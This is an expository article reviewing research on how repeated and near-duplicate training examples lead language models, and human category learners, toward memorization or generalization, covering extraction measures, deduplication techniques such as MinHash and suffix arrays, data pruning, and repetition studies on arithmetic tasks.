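# When redundant training examples teach generalization and when they teach rote copying

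## What counts as repetition, memorization and generalization

People and machine-learning systems both learn from examples, many of them redundant. A child hears the same nursery rhyme every evening, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, processes the same legal notice from thousands of web pages. Redundant examples can teach a learner a rule that applies to new cases, or only how to reproduce the examples. Psychologists who study how people learn categories and engineers who choose training data for neural networks have both investigated what determines which of these happens, but they often use the same words in different senses.

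A learner can see a fact 100 times in the same sentence, or once in each of 100 different sentences. Either way, it will probably be able to complete a familiar sentence afterwards. The difference shows when it is asked a question that no training sentence explicitly answers. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this comparison on Qwen3-4B, an open language model. The researchers invented facts, for example that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C, and trained the model on each fact for 192 steps, one example per step. In one condition the model saw the same statement in two fixed formats, about 96 times each. In the other it saw 24 different restatements and recall questions, 8 times each.

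The model then had to answer new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside. Strict grading accepted only the right conclusion (no, the cold would melt it). Lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the fact without reaching that conclusion. Lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 27.4 percentage points after training on the fixed statement and by 5.4 points after training on the varied examples. None of the 24 examples worked through an application of the fact, so they gave the model no practice at such questions.

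An older and starker result comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. After 540 passes over a set with one biography per person, a model could reproduce the text almost word for word. It was then trained to answer questions about half of the people and tested on the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies it had also seen. It got 9.7% right. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, it got 96.6% right.

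### Kinds of repetition

An exact copy is a training example identical to another, word for word or pixel for pixel. A near-duplicate differs from another example only in small details. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that a collection of news articles included stock-market notices that followed one template and differed in little more than the company, date and prices. They counted two articles as near-duplicates if their similarity score, based on how few edits turn one text into the other, exceeded 0.7. By that rule, about 38,000 of the 2.01 million articles had at least one near-duplicate.

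Varied presentations keep the content and change the wording, the order or the language. When engineers add reworded versions to a training set on purpose, they call it paraphrase augmentation. Paraphrases differ from near-duplicates such as the stock notices, which use the same wording to state different facts. A filter that searches for overlapping text will therefore catch the notices but miss most paraphrases.

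The timing of repetitions also matters. Psychologists call practice massed when repetitions follow one another directly, spaced when gaps separate them, and interleaved when repetitions of different categories alternate. O'Neill and colleagues used massed practice, training the model on each fact alone before moving on to the next. Ordinary language model training shuffles the examples, which incidentally spaces out most repeats.

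### Why training loss and held-out loss part

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. During training, a program adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is zero if the model always gives that token a probability of 1. An epoch is one full pass over the training set.

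Held-out loss is the same quantity measured on text the model was not trained on. At first both losses fall, because the model is learning grammar and common phrases, which help it predict any text. Once it has learned most of what the documents have in common, further epochs lower the training loss mainly by teaching it details that help only with the documents containing them, such as phone numbers and misprints, and its predictions on other text can get worse. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 epochs, and accuracy on held-out text began to drop at around the fifth. By the end, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in news articles from their training sets and 31.1% in other news articles.

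### Measures of memorization

Memorization is performance on a training example that depends on having seen that example. The usual test on language models is extraction, which means getting a model to output a passage of its training text, usually by prompting it with the opening words. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data and picking the likeliest token at every step. For example, a phone number in the training data is extractable if the model supplies the digits when prompted with the words before them. In their experiments, the model had to reproduce exactly the last 50 tokens of each passage, about 25 words.

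Extraction tests both overcount and undercount memorization. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset, and it still completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. So some of the text counted as memorized is text that a competent model can guess. The largest model they tested completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450, so a failed extraction proves little about what the model has stored.

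Zhang and colleagues deal with guessable text by asking how much worse a model would do on a document if that document had been missing from training. For a document x, its counterfactual memorization is

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the text before them. Retraining for every document would cost far too much. They trained 400 models per dataset instead, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that any one document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent for about 300. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65. The stock notices scored under 0.04.

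The models may still have stored information about stock notices despite that low score, because removing one notice leaves its near-duplicates in place, and they teach nearly the same text. Among the near-duplicates in the news collection, texts with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization (a correlation of −0.39), whereas extraction becomes more likely with each added copy. An experimenter could remove the whole group at once and measure the drop, but the group has no clear boundary. If the experimenter removes every text on stock options, then every text on finance, the result gradually becomes a measure of how well the model generalizes from other subjects.

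The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on an artificial language with a known grammar and tracked three strings that occurred at different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The counterfactual comparison gave the opposite order. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with the rest of the language, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it, and training on it adds less. Ghosh and colleagues prefer an even stricter criterion, contextual memorization, which begins only when the loss on a string falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without the string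 reaches at any epoch.

Nobody can retrain a person with one example left out. Psychologists use old-new recognition instead: after training, participants see a mixture of training items and new ones and call each "old" or "new". Calling an old item old is a hit, and calling a new item old is a false alarm. The usual summary is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the participant cannot tell old from new. Homa, Blair and colleagues (2018), in *Learning concepts when instances never repeat*, taught students categories of nine-dot patterns, each category made by randomly shifting the dots of one prototype, its central member. Students who had trained on the same few patterns over and over called 90% of those patterns old, and 62% of new patterns from the same categories. For students who had never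 seen a pattern twice the figures were 77% and 78%, and d′ was close to zero. Whether these students had really kept no trace of single patterns is in dispute, and Hu and Nosofsky (2022), in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, explain the results with a model built on stored examples.

### Measures of generalization

Generalization is correct performance on cases that were not in the training set, and held-out loss is the easiest way to measure it. How well it does so depends on what was held out. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents about invented events and held out either some or all of the documents about an event. Held-out loss reached a slightly lower minimum when the model had trained on other documents about the same events. A more obvious problem with web text is that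 copies of the same text can appear in both the training and held-out sets, so a model can lower its held-out loss by memorizing. Zhang and colleagues found a held-out news article with the same text as a training article, and including that one article in training raised accuracy on the held-out one by 0.38.

Accuracy on new tasks is closer to what users want, but a model may fail because of the form of the question. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained on facts only as statements produced none of them when the request took the form of a list. When training also presented a fifth of the other facts in request forms, the models produced 74% of the facts they had still seen only as statements. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models improved on multiple-choice questions about events in their training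 documents, but they improved almost as much on questions about events left out of those documents.

The equivalent for human category learning is the transfer test, in which participants classify new category members after training. They get no feedback, since that would turn the test into more training. Homa and colleagues had students sort 48 patterns into three categories. The patterns were the category prototypes, which no student had seen in training, and slight, medium and strong distortions of them.

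A high score on memorization does not require a low score on generalization, or the reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li's models memorized the biographies in both conditions but could use them in only one. In work by Homa and colleagues, students who never saw a pattern twice classified new patterns well but showed no measurable recognition of old ones. Amnesic patients show a similar split. In work that *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* re-examines, they did significantly worse than healthy people at recognizing dot patterns but not at categorizing them, though the two tests followed different study material. A learner can also do well on both. Ghosh and colleagues found that, by the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, the model had memorized nearly all training strings of one artificial language and a sizable part of another, according to the counterfactual and contextual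 criteria. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes a related finding from image recognition, that networks with enough capacity to learn random labels for their training pictures still classify new pictures well when trained on real labels.

### The training budget and three designs

Comparisons between repeated and fresh examples rest on a piece of bookkeeping:

training budget = distinct examples × average repeat count

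The training budget is the total number of examples or tokens that the learner processes, counting repeats. In the opening case, both learners have a budget of 100 sentences, but one sees a single sentence 100 times and the other sees 100 different sentences once each. What counts as a repeat depends on the unit. If we count facts instead of sentences, both learners have seen one fact 100 times.

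"Adding repetition" can refer to three experimental designs, which change different terms of the identity. The table starts from 1,000 sentences, each shown once.

| Design | Distinct sentences | Training budget | Average repeat count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Adding copies: 100 sentences shown 10 times, the other 900 once | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1.90 |
| Replacing distinct examples: 100 sentences shown 10 times, no others | 100 | 1,000 | 10.00 |
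| Concentrating repeats, larger pool: 900 sentences once, 10 sentences 10 times | 910 | 1,000 | 1.10 |
| Concentrating repeats, smaller pool: 900 sentences once, 1 sentence 100 times | 901 | 1,000 | 1.11 |

Adding copies to a fixed set of examples also lengthens training, so an improvement may come from the extra training rather than the repetition itself. The most common way to add copies is to run more epochs. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on roughly 524,000 distinct documents for 60 epochs, or about 31 million documents counting repeats.

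Replacing distinct examples with repeats keeps the amount of practice constant. Homa and colleagues did this by showing one group 15 patterns 20 times each and another group 300 patterns once each. The two groups learned at about the same overall rate, and their transfer scores did not differ significantly overall. If the repeating group had done worse, the cause could have been harm from the copies or the loss of 285 other patterns. Deduplication, which removes copies or near-duplicates from a training set, is the reverse of this replacement if new text fills the gap, and the reverse of adding copies if training is shortened instead.

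In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained every model on 100 billion tokens. To isolate the effect of concentrating repeats on fewer tokens, their main comparison always drew 10 billion of these from a repeated pool, the part of a training set that a model sees more often than the rest. The pool could be 1 billion tokens shown 10 times or 10 million tokens shown 1,000 times. The number of distinct tokens is nearly the same in these two cases (91 billion and 90.01 billion), and the average repeat count is about 1.1 in both. A difference in held-out loss between them therefore comes almost entirely from how the repeats are distributed, which the average repeat count doesn't show.

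The same arrangement can arise as a side effect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept invented documents at 5% of each training batch, so smaller sets of documents repeated at shorter intervals. The smallest set consisted of bare fact sheets. The model memorized most of them, and they improved its performance on the questions less than any other set did. But the fact sheets were also the least varied in wording, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of faster repetition.

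## The case for removing redundant examples

By 2022, most developers of large language models who described their training data reported deleting duplicates from it, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a report on one such model. One reason is that duplicates waste computation. A model uses as much computation on the thousandth copy of a legal notice as on the first, though by then it has almost nothing left to learn from it. Repetition can also waste more computation than the copies themselves use. In the worst case that Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a model that used 10% of its training budget on a repeated pool did no better on held-out text than a model trained without repeats on two-thirds of the computation.

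Copies also make a model more likely to output its training text word for word, which matters if the text is private or under copyright. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B considered this reason enough to deduplicate, even if neither loss nor task scores improve. Finally, copies contaminate tests when a test question or a held-out document is also in the training set.

### How to find copies in a large collection

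C4, a widely used collection of English web text, has about 360 million documents, or some 65 quadrillion pairs, which is too many to compare. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built two tools that find duplicates without comparing every pair.

One tool finds passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one document, even if the documents otherwise differ. It joins all the documents into one long string and alphabetically sorts every suffix, meaning the text from some position to the end. For "banana" the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Suffixes that begin the same way end up next to each other, so "ana" followed by "anana" shows that "ana" occurs twice. The computer stores only the starting positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3), which form a suffix array. The tool finds every repeated passage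 by comparing neighbors in a single pass through the array, then cuts the passage from one of the documents.

This method misses many templates. C4 contains two flight advertisements, one for Halifax to Basel and one for Maui to Dubrovnik, that use the same sentences but differ every few words, so no long stretch matches exactly. For such near-duplicates Lee and colleagues used MinHash, a technique from the 1990s that estimates how much two documents overlap:

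1. Break each document into all its overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of runs that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains.
2. Apply a hash function, which gives every run a fixed but effectively random number, and record the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents share the same smallest number is s. This is because any run in the two documents is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the documents agree only if that run occurs in both.
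3. Repeat with other hash functions until each document has a long list of such numbers. Lee and colleagues used 9,000.
4. Split the list into 450 groups of 20, and treat two documents as a possible match if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group. A computer can look up such agreements without comparing documents pair by pair.
5. Check the possible matches with a slower, more exact measure, link the confirmed pairs into clusters, and keep one document from each cluster.

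Two documents agree on a given group with probability s²⁰, so

probability of a possible match = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that MinHash flags two documents as possible duplicates is 99.5% when their similarity is 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6. Grouping the hashes thus turns a gradual measure into something close to a cutoff. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash is especially good at finding templated pages, such as licenses that differ only in the names.

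### What deduplication changed

Lee and colleagues found that 7.2% of the tokens in C4 belonged to a passage that also occurred elsewhere in the training set, even though C4's builders had already removed some duplicates by a simpler method. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figure was 19.4%. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4.

They then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version, for about two epochs. Each model generated 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one epoch, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 belonged to a stretch of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. The share was 0.19% and 0.14% for the two models trained on deduplicated data.

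The researchers measured generalization by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On held-out C4 documents without near-duplicates, the three models had similar perplexity. On Wikipedia, removing repeated passages from the training data lowered perplexity by almost 3 points. Each model made about two passes over its own dataset, so the models with deduplicated data processed fewer tokens. They did no worse on these documents, which is good evidence that training on the deleted text wasted computation.

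The deduplicated models did worse on one group of held-out documents, those with near-duplicates in the original training set, as one would expect if the original model had partly memorized them. The same effect may explain a result in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), where small models trained on deduplicated C4 had a higher loss than models trained on regular C4. The paper measured the loss on regular C4, which has the same kinds of duplicates as the regular training text.

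Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's held-out documents and 14.4% of RealNews's had a near-duplicate in the training set. Such overlap had already distorted published scores. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.1 on held-out sentences with near-duplicates in its training set and 23.6 on the rest.

They also acknowledged drawbacks they had not measured. Some text is worth memorizing, such as facts or a public figure's words. A line that credits an author often recurs across many documents, so a tool that cuts repeated passages may remove the credit and leave the content.

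### How copying rises with repeat count and model size

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each string of 100 characters occurred in a model's training set and how often the model output that string when generating freely. The models they tested, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, output a string with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would output it 10 times as often. The models hardly ever output strings with a single copy. Doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the output of training strings, whatever their repeat count.

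They also had two of Lee and colleagues' models generate a million passages each. The model trained on the original C4 output 1.43 million different training strings of 400 characters, and the model trained without repeated passages output 68,000, about 20 times fewer. Deduplication barely changed how well the best detection method could tell copied strings from new ones. It scored 0.88 on the first model's output and 0.87 on the second's, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

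Free generation shows what a model might leak by accident. Carlini and colleagues came closer to the worst case by prompting models with the opening of each passage. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte dataset the models were trained on. Because a random sample would have contained few heavily repeated passages, the researchers drew 1,000 for each narrow range of repeat counts, up to about 900 copies. The share of passages that a model completed exactly rose linearly with the logarithm of the repeat count. It also rose with the logarithm of prompt length and of model size, gaining 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Given 150 tokens of context, a model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of the passages that had 100 copies. The GPT-2 models used for comparison did not improve in this way with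 size, so better guessing cannot explain the trend.

Carlini and colleagues then tested Lee and colleagues' models. The model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2% of passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original data. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that altered versions of these passages had escaped the filter.

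The estimates that deduplication cuts copying by factors of 3, 10 and 20 thus all come from one set of models, measured in different ways. Another weakness of the comparisons by repeat count is that researchers did not set how often each passage appeared. Text that appears hundreds of times on the web includes licenses, advertisements and lists, and some of it would be easy to memorize even from a few copies. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of models that learn by filling in deleted words, memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196 copies, because most passages in the lower range were mainly blank space.

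### Frequency relative to the size of the corpus

Wei, Godbole and colleagues solved this problem in *Hubble* by randomly choosing how many times each text appeared. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into ordinary web text between 0 and 256 times each, after removing any web documents that already matched them. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The inserted texts were the same in every case and made up at most 0.08% of the tokens.

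With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every measure when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Memorization therefore depends on how frequent a text is in the whole corpus, and a number of copies that is safe in a large corpus may be too many in a small one. After training on 16 copies of a biography in the 100-billion-token corpus, the larger model filled in a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt contained enough of the rest. The 1-billion-parameter models needed more copies to memorize as much.

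Enlarging the corpus also puts more text between copies, so the model may forget more before it reaches the next one. Results from six further models suggest that forgetting plays a part. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. When they inserted them all in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained on copies spread throughout. They recommend placing sensitive text early in training, as well as deduplicating it and diluting it in a larger corpus.

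Some models began to memorize the answers to inserted test questions after a single copy, but this did not carry over to new questions from the same test. In WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the model has to choose which of two words fits a blank, and many questions have a twin in which a small change of wording reverses the answer. Models that had memorized one question did worse on its twin than on questions unrelated to any of the inserted ones. When the researchers asked the memorized questions in a different format, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of copies rose.

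None of this damaged the models' general abilities, presumably because the inserted texts made up so little of the corpus. A developer who checks only overall performance would therefore not notice that a model has memorized private text.

### Text memorized after one exposure

Deduplication cannot prevent a model from memorizing text that occurs only once. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in two models trained on deduplicated data, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They focused on complex sequences because names, numbers and other sensitive details tend to be hard to predict. They counted a sequence as complex if a standard compression program could not shrink it below 80% of its original length. They then gave the model 32 tokens of a sequence and counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions separated its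 continuation from the next 64 tokens of the original.

The models failed to reproduce the vast majority of these sequences. They had memorized some, and on average this memorization did not fade with further training, although it varied for individual sequences. A model might fail to reproduce a sequence at one point in training and come close several thousand steps later, without having trained on it again. Adding random noise to the model's parameters could also recover such a sequence. The result of an extraction test therefore depends on when in training it is run, as well as on prompt length.

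It is less certain that these sequences occurred only once. Duan and colleagues excluded any sequence that shared a run of 30 tokens with another training example, but this filter misses looser variants. Two of their printed examples are an automatic reply from a help channel for Ubuntu users and a website's legal disclaimer. Texts like these exist in many versions online, and a model could have learned most of the wording from other versions. Wei and colleagues, who controlled the number of copies, found that models soon forgot inserted texts that did not appear again in training. Both findings may be right, since Wei and colleagues report averages over many texts and Duan and colleagues describe a small minority of sequences. Repeated sequences still made up most of what Duan and colleagues' models had memorized, so deduplication removes most of the problem.

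### Removing examples that are not copies

Data pruning extends the argument from copies to any example that adds little. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out which examples those are for a perceptron, a classifier simple enough to analyze mathematically. It computes a weighted sum of N input numbers and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sum's sign. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, is trained to recover the teacher's weights from P labeled examples. Inputs are hard if the teacher's sum is close to zero, which places them near the boundary between the two classes, and easy if they are far from that boundary. A real experimenter would not know the teacher's weights, so the experimenter uses a partly trained student to rank the examples by difficulty, keeps some of them, and trains a new student on those.

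Whether to keep the hard or the easy examples depends on the ratio α = P/N, the number of examples per weight. Each input multiplied by its label points partly in the direction of the teacher's weights and partly in random directions. The part along the teacher's weights is large in easy examples and close to zero in hard ones. When examples are scarce, a student trained on hard ones mostly fits the random part, whereas easy ones show it roughly where the boundary is. When examples are plentiful, the student already classifies the easy ones correctly and learns nothing more from them, so only the hard ones, which lie near the boundary, can correct its remaining errors.

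With randomly chosen examples, the student's error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the error takes twice as many. The error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the ranking is perfect and the fraction kept shrinks as the initial set grows. An imperfect ranking gives part of this gain, but the error eventually falls more slowly again.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers, including networks trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They ranked the ImageNet photographs by counterfactual memorization, which is how much less accurately a network labels a photograph when that photograph is left out of training. As the theory predicted, error fell faster with the number of photographs when they kept the hardest ones than when they chose at random. With small sets of images,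 keeping the easy ones worked better. By this ranking, the stock-market notices in Zhang and colleagues' news collection would be among the first documents removed.

The main practical obstacle is ranking the examples. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet and found that most worked poorly, and that the best needed labels and a lot of computation. They proposed a method that needs less computation. It sorts images into clusters by content and treats those far from the center of their cluster as hard. It did about as well as the memorization ranking as long as they kept at least 70 to 80% of the images.

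The theory also assumes that the teacher labels every example correctly, so that a hard example is always informative. But a web document may be unusual because it is garbled.

### Duplicates in meaning

Clustering by content can also find duplicates that share few words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which a pretrained network turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for examples with similar content. A clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into groups, so the program has to compare only examples within a group. If the similarity of two examples exceeds a chosen threshold, they count as semantic duplicates, and the program keeps one of them. Removing half the examples from a large set of captioned web images this way caused little loss of performance.

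In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) combined this step with Sorscher and colleagues' low-compute ranking. They removed semantic duplicates, clustered the rest again, and discarded the documents closest to the cluster centers. A 6.7-billion-parameter language model trained about 20% more efficiently on the remaining documents, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks rose by up to 2%.

How similar two documents must be to count as duplicates may depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared documents by their gradients. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters, so two documents with the same gradient have the same effect in training. The researchers altered each of 1,000 educational web pages in several ways, for example by dropping words, capitalizing every other letter,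 or translating it into Chinese, French or German. In weak models, a translated page's gradient was often no closer to the original's than an unrelated English page's was. In stronger models it was consistently closer, so the translation was more like a duplicate.

Stronger models also train on larger collections, where such duplicates are more common. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million pages from an already deduplicated collection and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbor. In samples of up to about a million pages, this similarity rose slowly and predictably with sample size. Above 10 million, it rose much faster. In a collection of machine-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

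They summarize the combined effect in a formula for the number of independent examples that a training set is worth:

effective examples ≈ min(n, K/ρ)

Here n is the number of documents processed, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in a model's gradients that depends on a document's meaning. In a made-up example, a set with 1 million distinct meanings is worth at most 10 million examples to a weak model with ρ = 0.1, and at most 2 million to a stronger one with ρ = 0.5.

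The experiments support the individual parts of this argument better than the argument as a whole. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on exact copies, which they describe as a worst case. When the pool of distinct documents was limited, the smallest models followed the usual trend and the larger ones fell further and further behind it. A developer who tests a dataset on small models could therefore underestimate how much its duplicates would harm a large model.

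A reworded document can still be useful even if its gradient is more similar to the original's. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer questions reliably only when each person had several differently worded biographies, and a filter that removed semantic duplicates would have left just one. These models were small, and larger ones may gain less from rewording, but Kazdan and colleagues did not test whether a model could use what it had learned.

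### When deduplication removes the better documents

The strongest evidence against deduplicating as thoroughly as possible comes from FineWeb, a public dataset that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Many pages occur in several snapshots, so the researchers first applied MinHash to all 96 together, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of them did little better on standard benchmarks than one trained on the data before deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model did clearly better, matching one trained on RefinedWeb.

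To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across all snapshots had removed about 90% of it. They trained one model on the remaining 31 billion tokens and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text only against itself. The model trained on the removed text did better. When they inspected the data, they found that the remaining text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

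The order of deduplication may explain this. If a page stayed online for years, only its newest copy was kept, so what remained of the 2013 snapshot was mostly pages that had later changed or disappeared. Deduplication across snapshots gave a page that had lasted ten years the same weight as one that had appeared once, and the short-lived pages were worse on average.

Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Milder ways of deduplicating across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, also made the models worse. The experiment mostly tested which pages to favor, so it doesn't show that repetition itself is harmless. The models trained on less than 2% of the 20 trillion tokens, so even a page present in all 96 snapshots would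 have appeared fewer than two times on average.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports a similar result for DCLM-baseline, another large web collection. Training on a small random sample of the whole collection worked significantly better than training on a sample drawn after removing duplicates. A random sample seldom contains the same document twice, but it is more likely to include documents that have many copies, which tend to be better in this collection. Training on one copy of each document with more than seven duplicates worked almost as well as the random sample, although this discarded over 96% of the documents.

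Some developers therefore use the number of copies as a sign of quality. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a training set in which a web document with 2 to 5 duplicates counts three times and one with more than 1,000 counts ten times. The developers chose these weights by judgment, with some guidance from small experiments. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb approach to many languages, reports however that the most heavily duplicated documents are generally of lower quality. The findings probably differ because of the order of the steps. DCLM-baseline had already passed a strict quality filter, so its heavily copied documents no longer included much spam. *FineWeb2* deduplicated first, when the spam was still there. It then restored extra copies based on estimated quality, a step it calls rehydration. This helped even in languages where deduplication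 alone had made little or no difference.

Other developers remove copies thoroughly, then use a direct rating of quality to decide how often to repeat each document. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents an open language model, deleted exact copies, used MinHash to remove 24% of the remaining 12.7 billion documents, and cut repeated boilerplate with a suffix array. It then showed the model the best-rated documents up to seven times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this scheme with twenty quality tiers, each with its own repeat rate. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed semantic duplicates, then sampled more heavily from clusters of documents it rated as valuable, many of them about education, health, law or programming.

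Much of the case against redundancy still holds under these schemes. The web's own repeat counts reflect templates, spam and crawler behavior as well as a text's value, and developers discard them before choosing their own. When the training budget is fixed, each extra showing of a good document replaces another document, usually a worse one. A gain therefore doesn't show that a second showing teaches more than an equally good new document would. One experiment in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* cut trillions of tokens down to billions, so good documents were plentiful. The best strategy was to take the highest-rated documents and show each of them once.

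## The case for repeating examples so that a model finds the rule

Developers usually repeat good documents because they don't have enough new ones of equal quality. A stronger view is that repetition can help even when new examples are plentiful, because some rules are so hard to find that a model learns them only if it trains on the same examples enough times. The main evidence comes from mathematical problems, for which an experimenter can generate unlimited new examples and knows exactly which ones are copies.

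### Fewer distinct examples, shown more often

In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on three such problems. They compared models with the same training budget but different numbers of distinct examples, so each repeat replaced a new example.

In the first problem, models with 35 million parameters had to find the greatest common divisor of two integers between 1 and 1 million. For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. About 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, so a model that always answered 1 would do well on a random test. Charton and Kempe instead tested 1,000 pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100 and counted how many of the 100 divisors a model could identify.

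Each model trained on about 1 billion pairs, counting repeats. Models with 25 million distinct pairs identified 62 divisors on average, those with 50 million identified 60, and those with 100 million identified 37. Models that received a newly generated pair every time identified only 27.

The best number of distinct pairs depended on the training budget. At a budget of 30 million examples, models with 1 million or 5 million distinct pairs were ahead, with 20 divisors against 13 for all the others. With more training, the models with 1 million pairs stopped improving at 21 divisors, and those with 5 million at about 38. Sets of 10 million pairs did best at budgets of 150 and 300 million, and sets of 25 million did best from 450 million upward. Across these budgets, the leading models had seen each pair about 6 to 42 times.

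The second problem was to multiply two integers of up to 1 million and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. Repetition determined whether the models learned anything. The table shows the results at a training budget of 600 million.

| Distinct examples | Average repeat count | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 |
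| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| About 600 million | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models that saw each example only once always answered 0, the most common remainder, which is correct about 3% of the time. Among models that did learn, accuracy stayed flat for a long time, jumped to about 51%, stayed flat again and then jumped to 99%. With 50 million distinct examples, 22 of the 25 models made at least the first jump.

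Charton and Kempe also extended the training budget to 2 billion examples. The models trained on each example only once still didn't learn the task, but 5 of the 19 models trained about 20 times on each of 100 million distinct examples did. A model that uses each example once might succeed with a larger budget.

The third problem was to compute the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. In earlier work by Charton, four-layer transformers failed on 10 × 10 matrices, and eight layers were needed. Charton and Kempe trained 30 four-layer models with 22 million parameters on repeated examples, and 4 reached 99% accuracy. Three of those were trained on 50 million matrices repeated 10 times each, and the other on 10 million matrices repeated 50 times each. None of the five models trained on single-use examples learned the task. This comparison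 is weak on its own, because at a success rate of 4 in 30, all five would fail about half the time, but the earlier failures of single-use models make it more convincing.

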